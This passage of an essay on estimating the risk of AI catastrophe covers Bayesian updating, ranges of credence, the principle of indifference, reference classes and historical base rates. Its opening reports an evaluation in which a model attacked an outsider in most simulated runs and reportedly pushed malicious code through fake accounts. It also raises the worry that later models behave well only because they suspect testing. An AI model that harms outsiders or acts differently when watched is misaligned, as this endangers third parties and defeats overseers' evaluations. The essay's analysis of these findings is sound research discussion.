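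These results are strong evidence against an innocent mistake. They also count against both clusters of views that Field found among AI experts. The AI stopped in 22 of 25 runs, but a controllable tool should have stopped in all of them, and an uncontrollable agent should not have stopped so often.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs, while two later Anthropic models did so in 0.3% and 0%. This drop fits the optimistic view that developers can correct such faults by ordinary means. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Pessimists would therefore expect the same drop, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends. The researchers say they can't tell which explanation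 is right, and Anthropic and AISI disagree about it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The incident should probably move most people's estimates of catastrophe a little. Suppose someone with a 10% credence thinks there was a 90% chance of such misconduct if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 60% chance if it isn't. The odds formula raises her credence to about 14%. But the same assumptions imply that if Mythos 5 had behaved well, her credence should have dropped to about 3%:

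> (0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.027

A pessimist who would not have made that reduction can't treat the misconduct as much of a warning. Similarly, an optimist who finds the later models' good behaviour reassuring should have been worried by Mythos 5's behaviour.

The essay is right that the incident alone hardly separates the two theories, but an experiment might. Researchers could give the later models tasks that the models can't tell apart from real work. If they behaved just as well, that would favour the optimists' explanation, and if the attacks returned, that would favour the pessimists'. Some pessimists would object that a still more capable model would see through the disguise. They may be right, but they should say so before the experiment, and then accept that a bad result wouldn't be much evidence for their view either.

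### A range instead of a number

People who think no single number is justified can still use a range. Someone with an imprecise credence might put the chance of AI catastrophe between 1% and 30% without picking a number within that range. She doesn't mean that the chance is about 15%, and she needn't think the middle of the range is more likely than the ends.

She can still learn from evidence by applying the odds formula to every number in the range. If she sees something three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, her range becomes roughly 3% to 56%. If what she sees is instead a tenth as likely, her range becomes roughly 0.1% to 4%.

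An imprecise credence fails if the range is too wide, but even a range of 1% to 99% can narrow with evidence. In the earlier example, one urn has three red balls for every black one, and the other has the proportions reversed. A cautious player says the chance that she has the mostly red urn is between 1% and 99%. She draws a ball and puts it back ten times, getting red every time. These draws multiply her odds by 59,049 (3¹⁰), so the bottom of her range rises from 1% to 99.8%.

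Suppose another player, wanting to assume nothing, starts with the full range from 0 to 1. After he sees the same ten red balls, his range is still 0 to 1. A credence of one in a million has risen to nearly 6%, but one in a billion has risen only to about 0.006%, and smaller starting credences always end up even closer to 0. Credences of exactly 0 or 1 don't move. However many red balls he draws, he will never learn anything about the urn. Philosophers call this problem inertia.

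Anyone who claims to be totally ignorant about AI has the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor can't treat every number from 0 to 1 as equally open, because they want governments to respond better to new evidence. People can learn from evidence only if they exclude the extremes, and they need reasons to do so. Alexander's bookshelf test and the formula in *Probing the Improbable* provide some. But someone who settles on a range of 1% to 30% now has to justify two exact numbers instead of one, and explain, for example, why the range doesn't begin at 0.1%.

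### Scenarios for insurers

Narayanan and Kapoor object that there are no past cases to count. Carpenter and colleagues reply, in effect, that people often have to work to make harms countable. Modern medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that let researchers compare the side effects of drugs. *Dark Speculation* proposes something similar for AI disasters that haven't happened yet.

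Their model is an exercise in which the American government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta and scattering radioactive caesium. The scenario specified the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had ever happened, but each insurer could look up which of its customers were in the contaminated area and estimate what it would owe them.

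For AI, an agency would write an equally specific story about a disaster, and underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would estimate its likelihood and the damage it would do. The agency would combine their estimates, publish the result and start again with a new story. If underwriters expected a disaster to happen once in 200 years and cost $50 billion, that disaster would add $250 million a year to expected losses. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the story writers independent of the underwriters. They hope to counter the assumption that nothing worse can happen than what has happened before, but also to calm excessive fears, since underwriters could give implausible stories very low probabilities.

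The Atlanta exercise demonstrates only the easier half of this. It mainly asked insurers how much they would lose if the bomb went off, which they could estimate from property records and some physics. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask how likely the event is. Underwriters will soon have similar cases to go on for an AI-assisted theft or power cut, but they will have none for a permanent takeover, so their estimates of that will be as hard to check as anyone else's.

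Adding up the probabilities of the stories also gives only a partial total, because it leaves out every disaster that nobody has written about. Reading a detailed account of a blackout might help a city prepare much better for one, but it won't show whether the overall chance of catastrophe is 1% or 30%. Carpenter and colleagues do not claim that such stories can eliminate this deep uncertainty.

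### Low estimates and policy

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either, so their argument applies to LeCun's low estimate as much as to Yudkowsky's high one. There are no past cases from which to calculate a risk of 1 in 10,000, no theory predicts it, and no forecaster has a record that would support it.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't always write as though no number is justified. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a P(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which puts their threshold for optimism near 0.015%. They suggest that even the superforecasters' low estimates may be far too high, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. That bias may well exist, but they set aside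 the reasons why forecasters might err in the other direction, arguing that people who want restrictions must provide the evidence. This is an argument about policy and can't show that the risk is small.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is tiny, but thought they should also help if it is large, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could know what restrictions would do to a risk that is so hard to estimate. The objection seems right, because predicting the effect of restrictions also means making a judgment about an unprecedented future. Narayanan and Kapoor promise to defend their claim in a later essay,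 and it would need its own evidence.

Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which P(doom) doesn't measure. Scientists can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody acts and compare it with the risk if someone deflects it. AI has no obvious "do nothing" case, because companies already try to make their products controllable so they can sell them. Two officials who agree on a P(doom) of 10% could therefore disagree about how much a new law would change the risk.

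Some decisions are easy even with a very wide range. Requiring companies to report incidents like the one in July would be a small burden and would be useful whether the risk is 0.01% or 50%. Other decisions are much harder. Suppose that delaying advanced AI would halve the risk of catastrophe but do 1% as much harm as a catastrophe would. The delay is then worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. Someone whose range runs from 1% to 30% can't say whether it is. If she gives priority to avoiding the worst outcome, she will support the delay. If she accepts a restriction only when it is worthwhile at every number in her range, she will oppose it.

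## Whether unknown outcomes deserve equal weight

The principle of indifference gives every possibility the same credence unless there is a reason to favour one, so someone with no evidence about AI can use it to reach a single estimate of the risk. The argument from counting AI goals relies on it, as does Alexander's 50% for total ignorance. An optimist could equally use it to put the risk at 1% by listing a hundred possible futures, only one of them fatal.

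The classic version comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture. He calculated the chance of an event by listing cases that people are "equally undecided about" and dividing the number of favourable cases by the total. Two throws of a coin have four such cases, and three include at least one head, so the chance of at least one head is 3/4. Laplace knew that cases could be unequally likely, and called working out their true weights one of the most delicate points in the theory. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the rule its present name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and immediately warned that it can lead to contradictions.

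### Where equal weights work

The principle works well for dice partly because people know how dice behave. The philosopher of science John Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that people make dice as near-perfect cubes and roll them hard, so they know that each face is equally likely to come up. The same goes for a well-shuffled pack of cards. If someone reaches blindly into an urn of black and white balls, the colours make no difference to which ball comes out. But Keynes imagines an urn in which the black balls are iron and the white ones tin, and someone pulls them out with a magnet, which attracts only the black ones. Before using the principle, people have to judge that the differences they know about don't matter, and that takes some knowledge of how the outcome is produced.

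Even with coins, it is hard to assign probabilities without knowing how they were arranged. Norton describes two coins on display. Two of the four possible arrangements have one head and one tail, so anyone who has studied probability will give that result a probability of one half. That is right if someone tossed the coins, but if a collector laid out two copies of a rare coin to show both its sides, one head and one tail is nearly certain.

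Equal weights can still seem right when there is no physical symmetry. In *Simplicity and indifference*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. With no further evidence, a detective would be wrong to be confident that the gardener did it, and giving each suspect a probability of about a third seems sensible. But that figure depends on dividing the possibilities by person. If the detective instead gave equal weight to "someone who works outdoors" and "someone who works indoors", the gardener's probability would rise to a half.

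### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, describes a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the chance that a cube has an edge of 1 cm or less? Giving equal weight to equal ranges of length leads to 1/2. But a cube with a 1 cm edge has faces of 1 cm², out of a maximum of 4 cm², and a volume of 1 cm³, out of a maximum of 8 cm³. Giving equal weight to equal ranges of area therefore leads to 1/4, and to equal ranges of volume, 1/8.

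All three answers describe the same cubes and are based on the same information. Learning how the factory makes the cubes might settle which answer is right. If a machine picks an edge length at random, 1/2 is right, and if it pours out a random amount of molten iron, 1/8 is right. But the principle was supposed to help people who don't have this information.

The principle has had one famous success in predicting an experiment. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon worked out how often a needle dropped on a floor of parallel lines, two needle lengths apart, would cross a line. He gave equal weight to every angle and every distance from the nearest line, and got 1/π, or about 32%, which closely matches experiments. But van Fraassen shows that one can also describe the needle by how far its tip reaches towards the line, instead of by its angle. Giving equal weight to every such reach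 yields 25%. A good reason to prefer Buffon's choice is that the answer shouldn't change if someone turns the floor. Even so, van Fraassen attributes the success to the fact that nature happened to fit the assumption.

### Four lists of AI outcomes

People can list the outcomes of advanced AI in at least as many ways as they can measure a cube.

| List | Weight of each entry | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
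| Catastrophe, or no catastrophe | 1/2 | 50% |
| A hundred scenarios, one of them fatal | 1/100 | 1% |
| Extinction, disempowerment, or flourishing | 1/3 | 67% |
| Every number of survivors from 0 to 10 billion | About 1 in 10 billion | Almost zero (extinction only) |

Nora could get a reassuring number from the second list and Felix an alarming one from the third, without learning anything about AI. They could also change their numbers by adjusting their lists. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander applied the hundred-scenario argument to his alien starship example and remarked that a cleverer list would bring the danger below 0.5%. Felix could raise his number by splitting disempowerment into a takeover by a company's AI, a takeover by an army's AI and a slow loss of influence. Four of his five outcomes would then be bad, so equal weights would put the risk at 80%.

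Alexander objects that the scenarios on such a list are not equally specific or equally likely. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than a story in which their religion requires them to give gingerbread to one civilisation every 555 galactic years. Keynes makes a similar point about a man who comes from an unknown country. If each option gets equal weight, the probability that he comes from France is a third when the options are France, Great Britain and Ireland, but a half when they are France and the British Isles. Keynes thinks it implausible that knowing more names for the parts of a region is evidence about its population. Similarly, the number of AI disasters that writers have named reflects how hard they have worked and is weak evidence about the risk.

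The fourth list has two flaws, although it looks more objective because anyone could in principle count the survivors. It treats zero survivors as no more likely than 3,141,592,653, but an AI that had set out to kill everyone would be very unlikely to stop with that many still alive. It also leaves out loss of control, since all ten billion people might survive under an AI's rule. Giving each person a separate 50% chance of survival makes extinction even less likely, about one in 2 to the power of eight billion for today's population. That calculation assumes that each death is independent of the others, which is false for most ways AI might kill people.

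Averaging the lists doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which lists are included. The four in the table average about 29%. Without the hundred scenarios the average is 39%, and with Felix's list of five added it is 40%. Averaging applies the principle to the lists themselves, and we have no better way of deciding which lists to include than which outcomes to put on each list.

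### Alexander's 50%

Alexander's example of a statement that deserves 50% is "are bloxors greeblic?", in which nobody knows what the words mean.

The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons gave a probability of 1/2 to a similar claim, "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive". Keynes asked whether Jevons would have said the same if the claim had been that the coefficient was a perfect cube. He probably wouldn't have, because most people know that few numbers are perfect cubes and that a great many are positive. Jevons may have been relying on the part of the sentence he understood. Keynes also asked whether every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true for someone who knows no Arabic. The probability is 50% if a friend tossed a coin to decide whether to put "not" in the sentence, but a sentence from an encyclopedia is probably true.

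So 50% may be a reasonable answer about bloxors, but it fails for statements that people understand well enough to see how they are related. Keynes imagines a book whose cover nobody has seen. If "this book is red" gets 1/2 because there is no evidence either way, then "this book is black" and "this book is blue" must get 1/2 too. The three probabilities add up to 3/2, which is impossible, since the book can't be more than one of these colours all over.

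The same thing happens with extinction. If AI, an engineered virus and an asteroid each have a 50% chance of being the first thing to wipe out humanity, the probabilities add up to 150%, even though at most one of them can be first. And if "AI will seize permanent control" and "AI will seize permanent control and kill everyone" both have a probability of 50%, we have to conclude, without any evidence, that an AI that seizes permanent control is certain to kill everyone.

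Keynes explains that knowing what "red" means may be enough to show that "red" and "not red" are not comparable alternatives, because "not red" includes black, blue and every other colour. Similarly, people who understand the words "AI will cause human extinction" know that extinction requires everyone to die and that people would try to prevent it, but also that an AI able to copy itself might be hard to stop. These facts may not justify an exact probability, but they remove the reason for choosing 50%.

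Alexander doesn't use 50% for such statements himself; his estimate for AI is 33%. He also says that if there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he suspects it doesn't, because most things don't. Once people know what a question means, uncertainty alone can't justify an estimate of 50%, just as it can't justify a low one for Cowen.

### Symmetry and maximum entropy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes hoped to save the principle by asking which changes to a problem would leave a person's knowledge the same. Someone who knows nothing about the cube factory should presumably give the same answer whether she measures in centimetres or inches. For a quantity that is always positive, this requires giving equal weight to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so an edge between 1 and 2 cm is as likely as one between 2 and 4 cm.

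Van Fraassen shows that this works on a version of the factory in which edges run from 1 to 3 cm. (The method can't handle ranges that go down to zero.) With equal weight for equal ranges, the chance of an edge of at most 2 cm is 1/2 by length and 3/8 by area. With equal weight for equal ratios, the two answers agree:

> By length: log 2 ÷ log 3 ≈ 63%
>
> By area: log 4 ÷ log 9 ≈ 63%

The method breaks down when a problem involves adding as well as multiplying. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, and we want to know the chance that at least half of it is water. Jaynes's method gives 27% when applied to the share of water, but 50% when applied to the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes admitted that he could not solve this puzzle. He wrote that if people specify only complete ignorance, "we cannot hope to obtain any definite prior distribution".

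Survivors and deaths add up to a fixed total, as wine and water do in a mixture. In a future population of ten billion, the probability that fewer than 10,000 people survive is 40% if equal ratios of *survivors* get equal weight, starting from one survivor. It is about 1 in 23 million if equal ratios of *deaths* get equal weight, starting from one death. Jaynes's method therefore doesn't pick out a single list of AI outcomes, even when the list contains only numbers of people.

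In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) tries a stricter test, under which two descriptions count as equivalent only if they are identical apart from their labels. Suppose the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2, so that the ratio of wine to water does too. Swapping the words "water" and "wine" leaves this description unchanged. But the probability that there is at least as much water as wine is 2/3 if credence is spread evenly over the ratio of water to wine, and 1/3 if it is spread evenly over the ratio of wine to water. The contradiction therefore remains even under perfect symmetry, which AI outcomes lack. Swapping "extinction" and "flourishing" does change the description, because a flourishing civilisation can still die out but an extinct one can't recover.

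Jaynes's other proposal, maximum entropy, was to choose the most spread-out probabilities that fit whatever is known. Entropy measures this spread. To calculate it, one multiplies each probability by its natural logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign. For two outcomes, probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33, while 50% and 50% have 0.69, the highest possible. If someone knows only that a loaded die's rolls average 4.5, rather than a fair die's 3.5, maximum entropy gives about 5% to a one and 35% to a six, with the other numbers in between.

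Maximum entropy is a useful way to combine a little knowledge with a lot of ignorance, but someone must first list the possible outcomes. With no other information, the probabilities with the highest entropy are always equal, so the method gives catastrophe a 50% chance if the list is "catastrophe or no catastrophe" and 67% with the list of three, as before. Improving on these estimates would require a fact about AI that constrains the probabilities as the die's average does, and nobody has one.

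### Giving more weight to simpler theories

Another repair uses unequal weights from the start, and an example from Schwarz shows why this might be necessary. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens in the world, each either black or white, and the first 100 that people see are all black. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ ways to colour the rest. If each way is equally likely, some ravens are almost certainly white. Nobody could learn from experience, because the next raven would have an even chance of being white however many black ones people had seen. Schwarz suggests that we expect the remaining ravens to be black because that is the simpler theory.

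*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends the best-known version of this idea, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff kept every theory that fits the evidence and gave more weight to those with shorter programs, as in the earlier example of the rival theories of doom. Rathmanner and Hutter think his method essentially solves the problem of how to learn from experience. The method also includes a limited principle of indifference, since complete theories of equal simplicity get equal weight.

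The choice of programming language is a problem here too. Schwarz notes that any theory could be written as a single letter in a suitably contrived language. He thinks some languages must be objectively better than others, but doesn't know how to identify them. He also finds it "completely unclear" what the method implies about the cube factory.

If people could agree on a language, they would have a single list of every program in that language, but the list still wouldn't give them a usable probability of AI catastrophe. Each program produces a complete history of the world, so someone would have to add up the weights of all the programs whose histories include a catastrophe. No computer can calculate those weights exactly, and anyone making a rough calculation would first have to choose which histories to include, so people would be arguing about scenarios again.

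### White's defence

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that critics blame the principle for somebody else's mistake. He used a factory puzzle, but the argument is easy to follow with the list of three AI outcomes. Suppose someone accepts both of these claims:

1. The evidence supports "flourishing" and "extinction or disempowerment" equally.
2. The evidence supports "flourishing", "extinction" and "disempowerment" equally.

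It follows that the evidence supports "extinction" exactly as well as "extinction or disempowerment". White finds this absurd, because the second includes the first and another real possibility. This result doesn't depend on any probabilities, so the rule that equal support deserves equal credence can't be at fault. At least one of the two claims about the evidence must be false.

That may save the principle, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use it. If the first claim is true, the risk of catastrophe is 50%, and if the second is true, it is 67%, but both may be false. White's defence leaves open which list the evidence supports, and answering that would require the knowledge about AI that the principle was meant to make unnecessary.

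Norton accepts the step that White calls absurd. In Norton's view, a completely ignorant person should have the same degree of belief in "extinction" as in "extinction or disempowerment", because she has no grounds for either. These degrees of belief can't be probabilities, since the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must add. Norton concludes that the principle of indifference is nearly a platitude and that the mistake is to express ignorance as a probability. In the nineteenth century, the logician George Boole similarly proposed representing complete ignorance by 0/0, an expression with no definite value, instead of 1/2. Eva's *Principles of Indifference* also tries to restate the principle without numbers, in terms of being more or less confident in one thing than in another.

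Norton's proposal is consistent, but nobody could plan with it. Suppose two insurance policies cost the same, but one covers only fire and the other covers fire and flood. The second is the better buy, but a person who went only by Norton's degrees of belief would see no difference between them. Few people are so ignorant about AI that they would think extinction alone is as likely as either extinction or disempowerment.

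The philosopher James Joyce objects to a different part of White's argument. When someone has no more reason to believe one thing than another, the reasons may be too poor to compare rather than equally strong. Suppose Nora can't say whether catastrophe is more likely than not, and then reads that an AI company has dismissed two of its safety researchers. If her reasons had been exactly balanced, this small piece of bad news should make her think catastrophe more likely than not, but most people in her position would still say that they don't know.

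Joyce also argues that equal weights commit people to oddly exact beliefs. If someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and gives every possible bias equal weight, she must believe that the chance of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is exactly 17/101, slightly higher than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. It is hard to see how she could justify that comparison when she knows nothing about the coin's bias. *Impermissive Bayesianism*, a paper on whether evidence ever permits more than one reasonable credence, also finds White's defence unsuccessful.

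### Using the principle on a smaller question

People can still treat similar things alike. Keynes kept the principle of indifference as a negative test, under which two possibilities can't be equally probable if there is any relevant difference between them. Someone who gives 1% to each of a hundred AI scenarios has to believe that they have no relevant differences, and a critic can refute that by finding one.

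The principle is also safer when people know something about the process that will decide the outcome. In *Against Self-Location*, the philosopher of physics Emily Adlam (2024) denies that indifference is a basic principle of rationality. One of her examples is waking up without an alarm and not knowing the time. A sensible person doesn't give all 24 hours equal weight, because she knows roughly how long people sleep, but she might reasonably give each minute within the likely hour equal weight.

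Equal weighting can be reasonable for some questions about AI, such as which company will build superhuman AI first. Suppose three companies seem equally close, and Felix has no reason to favor any of them. He can give each a 1/3 chance of being first. If he thinks the risk of catastrophe would be 30% with the first company, 10% with the second and 5% with the third, his overall estimate is 15%. If he then learns that the first company has far more computing power, and raises its chance to 1/2 and lowers the others to 1/4 each, his estimate rises to about 19%. Equal weighting gave Felix the initial 1/3 chances, but he needed some other basis for the three risk estimates.

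## Base rates and the presumption that things go on as before

Felix could divide his credence evenly among three companies, but he had to get the three risk estimates from somewhere else. One obvious source is the past. Humanity has survived for about 300,000 years, through ice ages, plagues and all of its own inventions. People have often predicted its ruin, and so far they have been wrong. A sceptic can therefore argue that the probability of catastrophe should start very low, and that someone who has no idea how AI will turn out has no reason to move far from there.

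This argument is better than the one Alexander called a fallacy, because it bases its low estimate on the historical record instead of inferring safety directly from ignorance. Ignorance is only a reason to stay close to that estimate.

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, writes that most competitive forecasters start from past cases because stories about the future tend to be too specific to be probable. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which describes a training environment for AI forecasters, gives the same advice in its instructions, so that a "vivid but unrepresentative story" doesn't dominate the forecast.

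Suppose a couple planning a new kitchen estimate that the work will take six weeks, but their neighbours' kitchens took ten weeks on average. Ten weeks is probably the better estimate, even though the couple know far more about their own kitchen, because the neighbours' average includes delays from late deliveries and burst pipes that nobody puts in a plan. A base rate allows for causes that no one has thought of, which makes it especially attractive under radical uncertainty.

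### From 1% to 93%

Laplace's rule of succession turns a record into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is:

> (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession follows from giving equal weight, before seeing any cases, to every possible probability of the event between 0 and 1. It amounts to adding two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't, so no finite record can yield a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, counting 1,826,213 days in 5,000 years of history and putting the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands why it rises.

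In his Astral Codex Ten reply to Cowen, Alexander compared two records. There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has killed humanity. But there have also been about a dozen occasions on which an early human species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and Alexander says that the successor wiped out its predecessor every time. He describes the two base rates only as "about 0%" and "about 100%". Laplace's rule gives more exact figures:

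> Inventions: (0 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2) ≈ 1%
>
> Successor species: (12 + 1) ÷ (12 + 2) ≈ 93%

AI that surpassed people would be both a major invention and something like a more intelligent successor, so Nora could start at 1% and Felix at 93%. Alexander reports that readers of the forum LessWrong call this game "reference class tennis" and think the only way to win is not to play. Philosophers call it the reference class problem. As *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) explains, a single event belongs to many classes, and different classes give it different probabilities. The philosopher Alan Hájek concludes that every probability depends on how someone describes the event.

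The principle of indifference has the same problem, because people can list the possible futures in different ways. The reference class that fits best, machines that surpass people at everything, has no past cases. With *s* and *n* both at zero, the rule gives 1/2, which is Alexander's figure for total ignorance.

### What makes one class better than another

Some reference classes are still better than others, and both of Alexander's have faults. Most of the hundred inventions, such as spectacles and the plough, could never have killed everyone, so the fact that they didn't is little evidence about one that could. If only ten of the hundred were ever dangerous enough, Laplace's rule gives 1/12, or about 8%. Counting 10,000 smaller inventions instead gives 0.01%.

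The record of successor species is weaker evidence than it looks. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) say only that our lineage probably drove *some* related species extinct. As Steinhardt points out, a species can also disappear by evolving into another, and few people would call that a catastrophe. If successors wiped out only four of the twelve, the rule gives 5/14, or 36%. Also, none of these species designed its successor or had a chance to test it first.

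A reference class is more useful if whatever produced the outcome in the past cases is also at work in the new one. It also needs enough cases, and narrowing the class to get closer matches usually leaves fewer. It helps to choose the class before looking at the result, because it is easy to find one that gives the answer somebody wanted.

Forecasters can also combine reference classes. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt instructing a language model to think of several classes, estimate a probability from each, and weight them by how informative they are. Giving the inventions 90% of the weight and the successor species 10% produces a risk of about 10%. Equal weights produce 47%, and a split of 99 to 1 produces 2%. The choice of weights affects the estimate as much as the choice of class did. The weights depend on whether advanced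 AI will be more like a tool or a rival species, which is roughly what divided the two clusters of experts in Field's survey.

A base rate is also only a starting point. Suppose Nora starts at about 1%, or odds of 1 to 101, and then considers that AI systems can make and follow plans of their own. If she thinks this ability is 20 times as likely in a technology that will cause a catastrophe as in one that won't, her odds rise to 20 to 101, or about 17%. Felix can't make the same adjustment to his 93%. He chose the successor species as his reference class because he expects AI to be intelligent and to have goals, so he has already counted that evidence.

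### A ceiling on natural extinction

The long survival of the human species is the most impressive part of the sceptic's case, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worked out what it implies. They assumed that the risk of extinction from natural causes has been constant. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then:

> e^(−annual risk × t)

If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, so the risk is probably below that too, and a longer record of survival would lower both bounds.

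| Length of the record | Annual risk almost certainly below | Annual risk probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern human fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 315,000 years (an older fossil in Morocco) | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 million years (the whole genus *Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

Over a century, these ceilings range from about 0.7% down to 0.01%. They cover every natural hazard that has been present all along, including any that scientists have yet to discover. They also fit other evidence. For example, asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth only about once in six million years.

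The ceilings don't apply to AI, because the calculation works only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Our ancestors survived volcanoes for 200,000 years, but they never faced a machine more capable than themselves. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make this point about man-made hazards and use nuclear war as an example. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest ceiling in the table.

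A new hazard has no track record from before it existed. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without causing extinction, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/83, or 1.2%, that they will cause it in the coming year. That is probably far too high, but 81 years is too short a record to justify a much lower figure by itself. AI that surpasses people at everything doesn't exist yet, so it has no record at all.

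Even the risk from natural hazards may have changed. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the ceiling does not account for how old threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. A volcanic winter that scattered bands of hunters could survive might do more harm to people who depend on global food supplies. The review concludes that the risk of extinction is extremely low from natural causes and far more uncertain from human activity.

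### Histories that nobody could observe

The doubt that Tegmark and Bostrom raised about the collider study also applies to the record itself, because people can only find themselves on a planet where people have survived. Ćirković (2008), in *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes*, gives the example of a 20-km asteroid. Geologists will never find that one hit the Earth in the last million years, because such an impact would have prevented geologists from existing.

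Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated how much survivors' records can understate a risk. Suppose 1,000 planets like ours each have a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a given million years, and an eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone on the planet. Eruptions happen on 500 planets, and people survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Someone relying on the survivors' records would therefore estimate the risk of an eruption at 9%, when it is actually 50%, or 5.5 times as high. If eruptions were always fatal, no surviving planet would have one in its record, however likely eruptions were.

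The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), thinks this reasoning leaves out half of the evidence. He compares two ways of studying a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns almost nothing from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack. But if he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, he would have good evidence that the diet is healthy.

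Suppose eruptions are always fatal. A planet with a 50% chance of an eruption every million years has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting ten million years, while a planet with a 1% chance has about a 90% chance of lasting that long. If people find that their planet has had ten million quiet years, they should suspect that it is one of the safe ones. Thomas argues that this holds even though they could not have found anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian who has studied the Earth's history and would have known if life there had ended. She would take a long quiet period as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, and an Earthling who knows everything she knows has no reason to disagree.

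In the example of the 1,000 planets, the survivors' records understate the danger on planets where eruptions are common. But the longer people have survived, the less likely they are to live on such a planet, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out. His argument seems right, although he acknowledges that it relies on a disputed view about when people should match their credences to known chances. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also rejects the correction, but its author is "extremely uncertain".

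Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that survivorship could bias the record but find that it usually makes little difference. If species like ours faced extinction about once every thousand years, the few that developed science would have done so very quickly and would look back on about a thousand years of history, whereas humans have existed for at least 200,000. In the simplest of their models, correcting for the bias raises the ceilings on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The correction is large only if developing science takes almost exactly as long as humanity has existed. They doubt this, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

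So the record of natural hazards is still fairly reliable despite the objection, but it gives little support to the sceptic about AI, since even a perfect record of volcanic eruptions wouldn't cover the risk from AI. Ćirković and colleagues agree that the distant past is little guide to most man-made dangers.

Survivorship matters more for the list of failed prophecies, because anyone alive to read it will find that every prediction of human extinction has failed. By Thomas's reasoning the list is still evidence, but only about dangers that people really faced, and some of the scares involved no real danger. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander complained that people kept telling him AI would be safe because earlier fears, such as overpopulation, global cooling and coffee, had not come true.

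### Disasters that left survivors

Disasters short of extinction leave survivors to record them. Steinhardt collected wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour from Wikipedia's lists and found 85 that killed at least 0.1% of the world's population. Seventeen of these killed at least 1% within a decade, and 11 of the 17 have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% per year. Disasters ten times as deadly seem to be about ten times as rare, so the rate for disasters that kill 10% of humanity is about 0.2% per year, or 5% over 25 years.

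Extending this pattern to extinction gives a rate of 0.02% per year, or 1 in 5,000, which is nearly three times the highest of the ceilings on natural risk. Either the pattern stops holding at some death toll short of extinction, or the last five centuries have been much more dangerous than prehistory. Some of the underlying figures are also uncertain. Steinhardt suspects that older disasters are missing from the lists, and mentions a 97% fall in population around the time of the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago. But according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, more recent evidence makes it unlikely that the eruption nearly wiped out humanity.

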